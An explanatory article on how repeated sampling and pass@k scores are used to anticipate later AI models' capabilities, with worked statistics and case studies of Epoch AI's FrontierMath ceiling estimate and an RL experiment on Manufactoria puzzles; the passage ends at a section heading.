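# AI capabilities that repeated sampling of current models fails to anticipate

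## How repeated sampling is used to preview later models

Repeated sampling means running a language model many times on the same task and checking whether any attempt succeeds. Its answers are partly random, so a model that fails once may succeed on the tenth or thousandth try. Some evaluators use this to learn what the current model can do for a user who keeps trying. Others take a rare success as a sign of what a later model will do reliably, and this inference is a sampling preview.

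Repeated sampling can underestimate later models, which matters for safety. A model may fail on every attempt the evaluator can run, yet a later model, or the same model after more training, may solve the task. Such an ability is a missed capability. How surprising a miss should be depends on what the repeated failures establish, which can largely be calculated.

### Sampling and verifiers

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) writes the probability of a whole answer as the product of each token's probability given the text before it.

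An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a terminal or a web browser. One attempt by an agent is a whole trajectory, meaning every action it takes and every observation it receives. The harness is the software that supplies the tools and returns the observations. An evaluator with money to spend can use it for more independent attempts (sampling breadth, written k) or for more turns or tokens within one attempt (interaction depth), and neither is a good substitute for the other. Developers now routinely report depth. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows scores as curves over the amount of reasoning the model may do.

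Repeated sampling also needs a verifier, a person or automated check that decides which attempts succeeded. Examples are unit tests for a program, a proof checker for a formal proof, and a comparison with the known answer for an arithmetic problem. A success is informative only if it rarely happens by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten blind guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

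### pass@k and its estimator

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 63% in 100 attempts (pass@100) and 99% in 500 (pass@500). *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) popularized this measure, which came from earlier work by Kulal and colleagues. The paper applied it to Codex, an OpenAI GPT model further trained on code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests, Codex solved 28.8% of problems in one attempt and 70.2% within 100.

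Nobody knows p, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a sample. Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 answers per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k answers that contain only failures. It is tempting to put c/n in place of p in the first formula, but that shortcut comes out too low on average, and it does worst where successes are rare. Suppose one answer in 200 passes. It falls into exactly half of all possible draws of 100, so the estimator puts pass@100 at 50%; the shortcut gives 39%. With plentiful successes the difference hardly matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) takes 50 passes in 200 as its example, and there the estimator gives 0.948 for ten attempts against the shortcut's 0.944.

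Results also depend on the sampling temperature. Raising it evens out the token probabilities, which makes the attempts more varied. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred. An evaluator who runs a hundred attempts at the best temperature for a single attempt will understate the model's reach, the set of tasks it solves at least a stated number of times within a stated budget.

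The formulas have limits that recur in later cases. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the estimator is undefined when k exceeds the number of samples, so any prediction beyond that is extrapolation. The formulas also assume independent draws with a fixed p, so they don't cover an agent that reads its own failed attempt and tries again. A benchmark average also hides how success is distributed across problems. A model that scores 10% at one attempt might solve every problem a tenth of the time, in which case a hundred attempts will solve nearly everything, or it might always solve the same tenth of the problems and never the rest, in which case a hundred attempts add nothing. If c is zero, the estimator returns zero for every k it covers, whether the evaluator drew ten samples or ten thousand.

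### Why a preview can work

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. In the version with verifiable rewards, they sample several attempts at a problem, run a verifier on each, and adjust the model to make the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. For a given problem, this works only if some attempt succeeds. With 16 attempts per problem and a 1% chance of success on each, a batch has a 15% chance of containing a success. If the chance per attempt is one in 10,000, that falls to 0.16%. Kazdan and colleagues mention this as a practical reason to predict rare successes, since anyone training on hard problems has to make the batches large enough to contain some.

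Training turns occasional successes into reliable ones, so a model that sometimes succeeds at a task today is a good candidate to do so reliably later. Karan and Du offer evidence that a lot of measured progress happens this way. Researchers use the phrase "distribution sharpening" for the idea that a trained model mostly concentrates probability on answers the starting model (the model before the further training) already favoured. If this is right, it should be possible to get the same gain without training. Karan and Du wrote a sampling procedure that favours the starting model's likelier answers even more strongly, and applied it to three small open models. With no training, it nearly matched reinforcement learning on a standard set of mathematics problems and beat it on some tasks outside mathematics, so in those cases the starting model already had the ability but showed it unreliably.

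Even if a model never solves a task in repeated sampling, later models may still solve it. Training that learns from successes gains nothing from a task with none, but training on other problems, better data, a larger model or a better harness can all raise p on that task without a prior success. Researchers still dispute how far reinforcement learning by itself adds abilities the starting model lacked, and the Manufactoria puzzles bear directly on that question.

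### The evidence from 10,000 attempts

The experiments that made many-attempt scores familiar outside programming came in 2024. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, wanted to get more out of cheap models. They ran a range of open models on five benchmarks of mathematics, formal proof and programming, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. (For code, coverage is pass@k averaged over the benchmark.)

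Coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts, often over several orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, where models have to fix real bugs in open-source software, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, each attempt being a full multi-turn trajectory. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined two much stronger models, solved 43%. When Brown and colleagues gave Gemma-2B, a very small Google model, 10,000 attempts instead of one at competitive programming problems, its coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, which shows that a near-zero score at one attempt can hide a fair amount of ability. All of these models are now obsolete, but the shape of the curves has lasted.

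Two results from Brown and colleagues are reasons for caution about using repeated sampling to preview later models. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a set of mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.44% at 10,000. But when they chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because these methods often failed to pick out the correct answers the model had produced. Some of those correct answers were probably luck, since a check on the final number accepts a guess. Pythia-160M, a very small model, reached 57% coverage on the same kind of problem at 10,000 attempts, and it is hard to believe that it could solve more than half of them by reasoning.

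Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the programming problems, and none solved any in 10,000 attempts. They suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. Gemma-2B, about one-sixth the size of the largest Pythia, had a low but nonzero success rate on the same benchmark. Someone who could sample only from Pythia would have had no hint of Gemma's success.

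### Who uses many-attempt scores, and for what

The clearest statement of a sampling preview as a safety rule is an old one from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) quotes the rule, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because "a model passing a task 10% of the time can likely be easily improved". That is a sensible claim about what further work would do to the model, but ten tries is a little low for identifying such tasks. A model with a true success rate of 10% fails all ten tries about 35% of the time, so the rule would miss about a third of the tasks that a model passes 10% of the time.

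Stein-Perlman says that by 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI were giving their models a single attempt at tasks that test AI research ability. He objects that a real user can often try several times and keep the best result. Allowing several attempts can raise the score a lot. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of this kind, then about 0.72 after recalculating with several attempts.

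How developers score repeated samples varies by subject. The survey of developers' safety reports in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists pass@12 for hacking challenges, pass@5 for long-form virology questions, and often pass@1 for tests of whether a model could improve AI systems. For multiple-choice biology questions, it lists a majority vote over 32 answers. A majority vote makes sense there because guessing easily inflates pass@k, but it discards the rare successes needed to preview later models. In 2025, OpenAI staff used both pass@k and majority voting when they tried to estimate, before releasing an open model, the most harm anyone could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding more votes brought no further gain on the two biology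 tests where they tried it.

Epoch AI, a research group outside the AI companies, has explicitly used repeated sampling to forecast what later models will solve. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) counts the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, that at least one model had solved in at least one run. Epoch AI reasons that if a model can produce the right ideas even once, later models are more likely to solve the problem reliably. It notes that this requires random guessing to score close to zero. FrontierMath meets that condition because its answers are large integers or complicated expressions.

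Kazdan and colleagues are concerned with deployment. Some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day, and at a billion a day, an event with a probability of one in a million happens a thousand times. For a regulator worried about harmful outputs, these rare successes matter in themselves, not as a preview of a later model.

Both sorts of evidence are used in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says that these often assume that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see precursors before a dangerous capability arrives. Occasional success is the natural precursor to look for, but it never appears when sampling misses a capability. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, written for the Frontier Model Forum,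 an association of AI developers, partly allows for this. It advises a margin for later improvements in elicitation (the prompts, tools, budget and training that bring out what a model can do) and warns that a negative result may turn positive with a larger sample.

### What zero successes show

If a model fails all n attempts at a task, its chance of success per attempt, p, could still be above zero, but high values of p would make that many failures unlikely. The usual convention is to exclude any p that gives n straight failures less than a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n for more than a few dozen attempts.

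If a model fails all ten of its attempts at a problem, its chance of success per attempt, p, could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A thousand failures lower that limit to 0.3%, and ten thousand lower it to 0.03%. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on each of ten unsolved FrontierMath problems until it had failed 132 times. For each problem, p could still be as high as 2.2%, or about one success in 45 attempts, which a training procedure would easily find. The true value may be much lower, but an evaluator needs some reason beyond these failures to claim that it is.

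Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote that repeated sampling experiments like this lack the power to distinguish a zero probability from a small one. The probability is rarely exactly zero, because a language model gives every token some probability, and so every finite answer has some probability too. Brown and colleagues note that such a model would therefore solve everything with unlimited samples. This guarantee is of no practical use. If an answer needs 200 tokens and each has a probability of one in 100,000, the expected number of attempts is 10^1000. When an evaluator reports that a model "cannot" solve a task, it means that no solution was seen in the number of samples tried.

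The exception is when evaluators truncate the distribution they sample from, as many do. Chen and colleagues used a common method that keeps only the most likely tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a dropped token then has a probability of exactly zero, so more attempts at the same setting will never produce it. A cap on length likewise rules out any answer longer than the cap. The probability p therefore depends on the sampler, harness and budget as well as the model.

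### Three causes of a zero

Different causes can produce the same record of failures. The cause matters because it determines what would have to change for a model to solve the task, and how suddenly that would happen.

One cause is a long product of fallible steps. The model can do everything the task requires, one thing at a time, and almost never does all of it in a single run. Epoch AI's footnote has a small example: ten steps at even odds each succeed together about once in a thousand attempts, and it takes 709 attempts to have an even chance of seeing it happen. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach. Longer tasks are far less forgiving. Take 100 steps, all of them necessary and independent of one another, with no chance to recover from a mistake:

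| Success rate per step | Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance of one success | Chance that 132 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 26,000 | over 99% |
| 95% | 1 in 169 | 117 | 46% |
| 97% | 1 in 21 | 15 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 37% | 2 | practically nil |

At 90% reliability per step, ordinary sampling budgets are too small to reveal a success on the full task, and even 10,000 attempts would probably all fail. At 99%, the model succeeds on more than a third of its first attempts. The model already did each step well and improved by only nine percentage points, but pass@k on the full task would have shown nothing until most of that improvement had happened.

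Real agents can recover from mistakes, which makes the jump even easier. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its steps right, then learns to notice and repair nine in ten of its errors. Its effective success rate rises to 99% per step, and this one change moves the task from the top row of the table to the bottom. Real steps are not independent, so the figures illustrate scale and should not be used to forecast any particular task. The pattern is familiar from safety testing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 could find vulnerabilities and produce pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target without human help. We would expect that result if a complete attack required a long chain of steps to all succeed, but one missing skill near the end of the chain would produce the same result.

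A model can also score zero because it lacks a tool or is allowed too few steps. If a task takes 40 commands and the harness stops the agent after 30, the agent will fail on every attempt, but raising the limit might let it succeed. A missing tool is the likely cause in Epoch AI's comparison, where ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other model solved on any run. Epoch AI thinks search explains the difference, since some of the problems depend on adapting obscure published results. The Frontier Model Forum raises the same possibility about safety tests, where a model may fail with today's tools and the same model may pass with tools that appear later.

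On other tasks, the model lacks a skill or an idea, so it is extremely unlikely to produce some necessary step, and neither more attempts nor a better harness will help much. Pythia's 10,000 failures at programming are probably an example. Another likely example comes from the paper that popularized pass@k, in which Chen and colleagues found that GPT models without the extra training on code scored near zero on HumanEval, whether given one attempt or 100. A Codex model with only 300 million parameters, trained on a large collection of public Python code, solved 13.2% of the same problems on its first attempt.

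## FrontierMath: a ceiling estimated in 2025 and the scores that followed

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the models available that month could solve less than 70% of FrontierMath, its hard mathematics benchmark, even if run indefinitely. Newer models attempted the same problems until June 2026, when Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Both the newer scores and the errors in the problems affect how to interpret the October models' failures.

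### How the benchmark limits lucky guesses

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) presents a set of new, unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, often an integer or an exact symbolic expression. A script checks the answer against the known solution, and the model gets no marks for its reasoning.

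FrontierMath's design rule is that someone who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer. Repeated attempts weaken this protection. If every attempt were a blind guess with a 1% chance, 132 attempts would include at least one correct answer 73% of the time. Most answers are large or complicated enough to make lucky guesses far rarer than that, but shortcuts are harder to exclude. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* quotes Jay Pantone, who wrote two problems that models solved. He said the solutions were valid, but both relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended.

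According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1–3 of the benchmark range from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The original set had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. A few of these are public, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the scores cover only the private ones, 290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4.

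OpenAI paid for the benchmark and can see all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them. It can also see 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the rest to check whether OpenAI's models do suspiciously well on material the company has seen.

When FrontierMath launched, none of the six leading models that Besiroglu and colleagues tested solved more than 2% of the problems. A mathematician who later wrote problems for Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people expected machines to stay under 5% for years. Within months, scores were between 10% and 25%.

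### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

For the October study, Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1–3, with ten times its usual token budget. Because of a bug, the model ran at the medium reasoning setting instead of the high one. Epoch AI doubts that this changed the conclusions, but says the ceiling for the high setting could be a few points higher. It also had 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded. The table shows the number of problems solved at least once and the percentage points that each doubling of the runs added.

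| Runs | GPT-5 | Added by doubling | ChatGPT Agent | Added by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 (29%) | | 80 (27%) | |
| 2 | 101 (35%) | 5.4 | 99 (34%) | 6.9 |
| 4 | 114 (39%) | 4.5 | 117 (40%) | 5.9 |
| 8 | 123 (43%) | 3.3 | 130 (45%) | 4.8 |
| 16 | 130 (45%) | 2.1 | 142 (49%) | 4.0 |
| 32 | 134 (46%) | 1.5 | | |

Earlier experiments had suggested that coverage grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If that pattern held, enough attempts would solve every problem. With GPT-5, however, each doubling added less than the one before, by about one percentage point on average. If the gains keep shrinking at that rate, the next doubling will add half a point and the one after will add nothing, leaving GPT-5 at about 47%. Epoch AI allowed for the gains continuing longer than this and rounded the estimate up to a ceiling below 50%.

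The estimated ceiling changes little if the gains shrink by a constant proportion instead of a constant amount. From the first doubling to the fifth, each gain was on average about 73% of the previous one. Continuing that series forever adds roughly four more points, so GPT-5 would end up at about 50%. But five doublings are too few to distinguish a curve that flattens from one that keeps rising very slowly, and Epoch AI says it could not exclude a function that grows without limit.

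The estimate for all models together needed more guesswork. Epoch AI pooled every run it had, 127 in all, including 52 from its public leaderboard and 20 of a smaller OpenAI model called o4-mini. Together they had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. It then added three amounts:

- half a point for further runs of GPT-5;
- six points for further runs of ChatGPT Agent, whose gains would shrink from 4.0 to about 3, 2 and 1 before stopping;
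- another six points for all the other models, on the assumption that they had as much left to give as ChatGPT Agent.

With rounding, that comes to 70%. The sum assumes that the groups will solve different problems in future, but so far they have mostly solved the same ones. Of the 165 problems solved, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups into which Epoch AI sorted its runs. The headline estimate is therefore less than 70%. However, the figure for the other models has little evidence behind it, and Epoch AI offered it "for the sake of a bottom-line number".

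GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that no other group had solved, while ChatGPT Agent's 16 runs solved 14. Epoch AI is probably right that web search explains those 14, although OpenAI ran the attempts itself and its harness may have differed in other ways. If search does explain them, an evaluator would have learned more about those problems by giving GPT-5 a search tool than by running it another 32 times.

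### What 1,000 more attempts could rule out

Epoch AI checked its extrapolation by picking ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved and giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All of these attempts failed, as had the original 32 at each problem. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 would not solve many more of the 125 problems if it had another 100 attempts at each.

Ten problems are a small sample, though. If a quarter of the 125 had been solvable within another 100 attempts, a random draw of ten would have included none of the solvable ones about one time in twenty. By the usual 95% convention, the check therefore cannot rule out that about 30 more problems, or a tenth of the benchmark, were solvable. The shape of the curve is better evidence that the true number was small.

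Epoch AI's sampling had little chance of finding any particular problem that GPT-5 solves very rarely. In Epoch AI's example, a problem has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. It would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem at least once, and after 132 attempts the problem would still be unsolved 88% of the time. If all ten problems in the check had been of this kind, there would have been a 38% chance that none of the 1,000 new attempts succeeded. Yet a later model that got each step right 90% of the time would solve such a problem on 35% of its first attempts.

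The study is good evidence of what a user could get from GPT-5 with a few hundred attempts, but much weaker evidence of how close GPT-5 was to solving the remaining problems. Epoch AI did not claim otherwise. Its estimate was about the models of October 2025, so later models' scores cannot refute it.

### Tiers 1–3: scores up to March 2026

Epoch AI proposed judging future progress by whether new models solved problems that no model had solved before, which would be "a meaningful advance in capability", or gained only on problems that some model had already solved, which would be an improvement in reliability. Its earlier trend projection had the best score reaching 70% in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI found this believable because training could get most of the way there just by making models reliably solve the 57% of problems that some model had already solved.

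The comparison would require a list of the problems each new model solved. Epoch AI does not seem to have published one for Tiers 1–3. *AI in math*, Epoch AI's index of its work on the subject, lists no such study among its entries from October 2025 to September 2026.

Even without such a list, a high enough total shows that a model has solved new problems. Models had solved 165 of the 290 problems by October 2025, so any model that solves more than 165 on the same set must have solved some new ones. A score of 60% would mean 174 problems, at least nine of them new, and 70% would mean 203, at least 38 of them new. The actual number of new problems would be higher if the model missed some of the old 165, as it probably would.

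The scores stayed below that threshold through the winter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38%, and OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached a record 50% in March 2026. That is about 145 problems, all of which could have been among the 165. Five months after the study, one run of the best model still solved fewer problems than the pooled October runs, so repeated sampling had so far anticipated the scores on these tiers reasonably well.

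GPT-5 alone had solved 134 problems in 32 runs, and its estimated ceiling was about 47%, rounded up to 50%. Because the problems had not changed, GPT-5.4 Pro must have solved at least ten that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs. An evaluator with access only to GPT-5 would have had no sign that a model could solve those ten. Other models of October 2025 may well have solved them, and web search could account for the whole difference if GPT-5.4 Pro had it for these problems, as it seems to have had on Tier 4. Even so, the pooled runs were a better guide to the next model than GPT-5's own runs, because they included different tools and training.

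### Tier 4: which problems were new

For Tier 4, Epoch AI did publish running counts of the problems any system had ever solved. The starting point is *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from autumn 2025, when GPT-5 Pro held the record with six of the 48 problems solved and all systems together had solved nine.

| Date | Record holder | Solved by the record holder | Solved by any system so far |
|---|---|---|---|
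| Autumn 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 | 9 of 48 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 | 25 of 48 |

The last row comes from *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Google DeepMind system that coordinates many agents built on Gemini models. Epoch AI ran the test, and the system's developers did not see the problems. The system solved 23 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved, and missed two that an earlier system had solved. The number of problems solved by at least one system therefore rose from 22 to 25.

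In seven months, systems solved 16 of the 39 problems that none had solved in the autumn. At most two of the 16 depend on corrections to the benchmark. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that a faulty grader had rejected correct answers to one problem, including an answer from GPT-5 Pro, and that the statement of another problem was wrong.

The January record can be split, as Epoch AI had asked, into gains from better reliability and gains from newly solved problems. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, systems had collectively solved 13 problems, and the best single score was nine. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and four others. In this one case, better reliability therefore accounts for two of the six problems gained over the previous record, and newly solved problems account for four.

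In the same counts, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of the 13 problems that had been solved before (85%) and four of the 35 that had not (11%). The AI co-mathematician solved 20 of 22 (91%) and three of 26 (12%). This supports the October study's reasoning that once any system has solved a problem, the next strong system will probably solve it too. A given record holder had only about a one in nine chance of solving a problem with no earlier success, but there were many such problems, and a new record holder appeared every few months.

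The 16 problems can't all be counted as missed capabilities, because systems had made far fewer attempts at Tier 4 than at the easier tiers. GPT-5 Pro had only two runs in the autumn. It solved six problems in each and eight in total, so each run missed two problems that the other solved. Another 50 or 100 attempts might well have solved some of the 39 unsolved problems. In March 2026 Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting ten more times on Tier 4. One of these runs solved a problem that no model had solved before, which is the kind of early evidence evaluators want from repeated sampling.

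The evidence is incomplete for both sets of problems. Epoch AI sampled heavily on Tiers 1–3 but did not publish which of those problems later models solved. It tracked which Tier 4 problems models solved but had done little sampling on that tier beforehand.

Some of the progress came from tools and outside information rather than better models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model underneath much of the AI co-mathematician, solved nine problems (19%) in Epoch AI's standard harness. The full system solved 23 (48%) without requiring a new model. Zheng and colleagues credit the parallel lines of investigation, the rounds of review and the tools, and acknowledge that their system had no token limit and probably cost more to run. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.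 GPT-5's success rate on that problem without the preprint would be a poor predictor of how a model that can search for it would perform.

At least one of the problems still open in January seemed to be one that more attempts would not solve. Its author told Epoch AI that models probably go wrong because they make a plausible assumption and don't try to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to attempt the proof, and doing so can reveal that the truth is subtler. A model that skips this step can produce the same wrong answer hundreds of times, but a small change in how it checks its work could be enough to correct the error.

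### The corrections of June 2026

On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were correct. A human review followed, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a corrected set, v2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 problems corrected and five removed in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, were corrected or removed. At the time of the October study, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be safe.

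Errors matter especially for repeated sampling because, if the stored answer is wrong, a model that solves the problem every time scores zero every time. A better model then fails more consistently than a worse one. This had already happened with one of the public sample problems, which had a misprinted statement. Several models had found the right answer to the problem as printed but received no credit. GPT-5 Pro's rejected answer on Tier 4 is another instance. A bad verifier can therefore cause a zero, as can a long chain of steps, a missing tool or a missing skill, and no number of attempts will reveal the bad verifier unless someone reads the answers.

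It is unclear how much of the October ceiling was due to such errors. Among the 290 private problems, between 118 and 128 were flawed, depending on how many of the flawed ones belonged to the ten public samples. In October, 125 of the private problems remained unsolved by any model. The totals alone don't show whether these were nearly the same problems as the flawed ones or entirely different ones. A model may succeed on a flawed problem by guessing what the author meant, but it is hard to believe that there was no overlap. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch AI's posts, scores rose across the board after the correction, while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. Some of the ten problems that GPT-5 failed 132 times may have had no acceptable correct answer at all.

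Epoch AI subtracted an assumed 10% of errors from the 30% of FrontierMath above its ceiling and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was out of reach. That subtraction no longer works because the error rate in these tiers is over 40%. The share of problems that were both valid and beyond the models of October 2025 may have been much smaller than 20%.

A score above 57% on the old set would have proved that a model had solved new problems, but since the corrections a model can pass 57% with no new ability. It may get credit for answers that the old key rejected, or solve a problem only because the statement has been repaired. To separate these effects, Epoch AI would have to regrade the October answers wherever only the key had changed and rerun the October models wherever the statement had changed. It did compute v2 scores for some notable models, but the overall scores don't show which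 problems each model solved.

Tier 4 still allows a lower bound because the later score is so high. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% for the new model of that name. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems, two of them public. A score of 98% on the 41 private problems means that the model missed one. Subtracting the 12 problems that Epoch AI corrected in June, the two it had repaired in January and the nine that some system had solved by autumn 2025 leaves at least 18 private problems that were sound from the start and that no system had solved when Epoch AI published its October study. GPT-6 Astra solved at least 17 of them.

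That number calls for some caution because OpenAI had access to many of the problems. Earlier OpenAI models showed no sign of benefiting from this access. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the held-out Tier 4 problems and 18% of those OpenAI could see, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% and 25%. The AI co-mathematician, built by a competitor and tested blind, had also solved at least a dozen problems that were unsolved in the autumn, so the broad result is hard to explain by leaked answers. Nobody had made a few hundred attempts per problem in October 2025, so it is unknown whether that many would have produced early successes on some of those 17.

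## Manufactoria: a puzzle language learned after 128 failed attempts per problem

The FrontierMath models differed in training, size and tools, so it is hard to tell what made the later ones succeed. A cleaner experiment takes one model, trains it further, and tests it on the same kind of problem before and after. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles in a small programming language of their own. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with four billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After further reinforcement learning, it solved nearly all of them.

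### The puzzle language

Manufactoria is a browser game from 2010 in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of coloured marks. Sun and colleagues turned the game into text, so that a factory becomes a short program made of two kinds of node. A puller node removes the first colour on the tape and sends the robot to a different node depending on that colour. A painter node adds a colour to the end of the tape. The factory accepts a robot that reaches the end node and rejects one that runs out of places to go or circles forever.

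The main experiment uses a family of puzzles called HAS, in which the program must accept every tape that contains a given sequence of colours and reject all others. If the sequence is blue, red, red, red, a correct program keeps track of how much of it has just been read. After blue and red, another red moves the program forward, while a blue sends it back to where it had read only the first blue, because the new blue might be the start of the sequence.

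Sun and colleagues print one of the starting model's failed attempts at this puzzle. The answer describes the right plan, a machine whose states record progress through the run, but its program rejects the robot at the first wrong colour, so it would accept only tapes that begin with the run. As printed, the program also omits the node types that the language requires. The trained model's program sends the robot back to the correct point after each wrong colour and also handles yellow and green marks.

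By varying the run of colours, Sun and colleagues produced 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. They give several reasons for thinking that no model had seen anything like them in its training data:

- players had published solutions to the original game only as images on old websites;
- the text version of the language is new;
- the puzzle families are new too, and not copies of the game's own levels;
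- two node types with such limited functions call for strategies unlike those of ordinary programming.

The first three reasons are convincing. The last is weaker, because computer science courses routinely teach how to search for a run of symbols with a finite-state machine, and the model named this method in its failed attempt. The prompt also explains the whole language and includes a small example program. Training therefore probably only had to teach the model to carry out the method without mistakes in an unfamiliar notation. All 100 test puzzles can be solved with the same method, so the result is better counted as one missed capability than as a hundred.

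### From zero to nearly all

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same problem with one another. For each puzzle the model writes a group of 16 programs, and each program i receives a reward r_i. The training then makes a program more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage of program i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

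If the reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 otherwise, and all 16 programs fail, then every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The puzzle then has no effect on the model, which is known as the zero-reward problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that this occurs on exactly the problems from which a model would have the most to learn.

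Sun and colleagues tried three training schemes on the HAS puzzles. With the pass/fail reward alone, the model made no progress. They then gave partial credit, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. The model began to improve but stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. The third scheme started with partial credit and then switched to the pass/fail reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the finished model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

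In pass/fail training, a model learns only from successes, so the long flat stretch must have contained some. Each step used 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.01%, that gives one correct program about every 13 steps, and at 1% it gives nearly eight per step. Someone who sampled the partly trained model 128 times on a puzzle would have had about a 1% chance of seeing at least one success at the lower rate and a 72% chance at the higher one. Sampling that found no successes before training could therefore have given some warning shortly before the jump.

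The jump may also have been less sudden than it looks. If the success rate grew by a constant factor at every step, it would take as long to climb from 0.01% to 1% as from 1% to nearly 100%, but only the second climb would be visible on an ordinary chart. Some acceleration is natural, because more successes give the model more to learn from. Sun and colleagues call the jump "grokking", a word other researchers had used for what happens when small networks memorize their training examples and much later learn the general rule. The comparison is loose, because here the success rate on the training puzzles stayed low until the jump.

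Sun and colleagues saw the same long plateau and sharp rise when they trained Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, on the HAS puzzles.

### What the partial credit revealed

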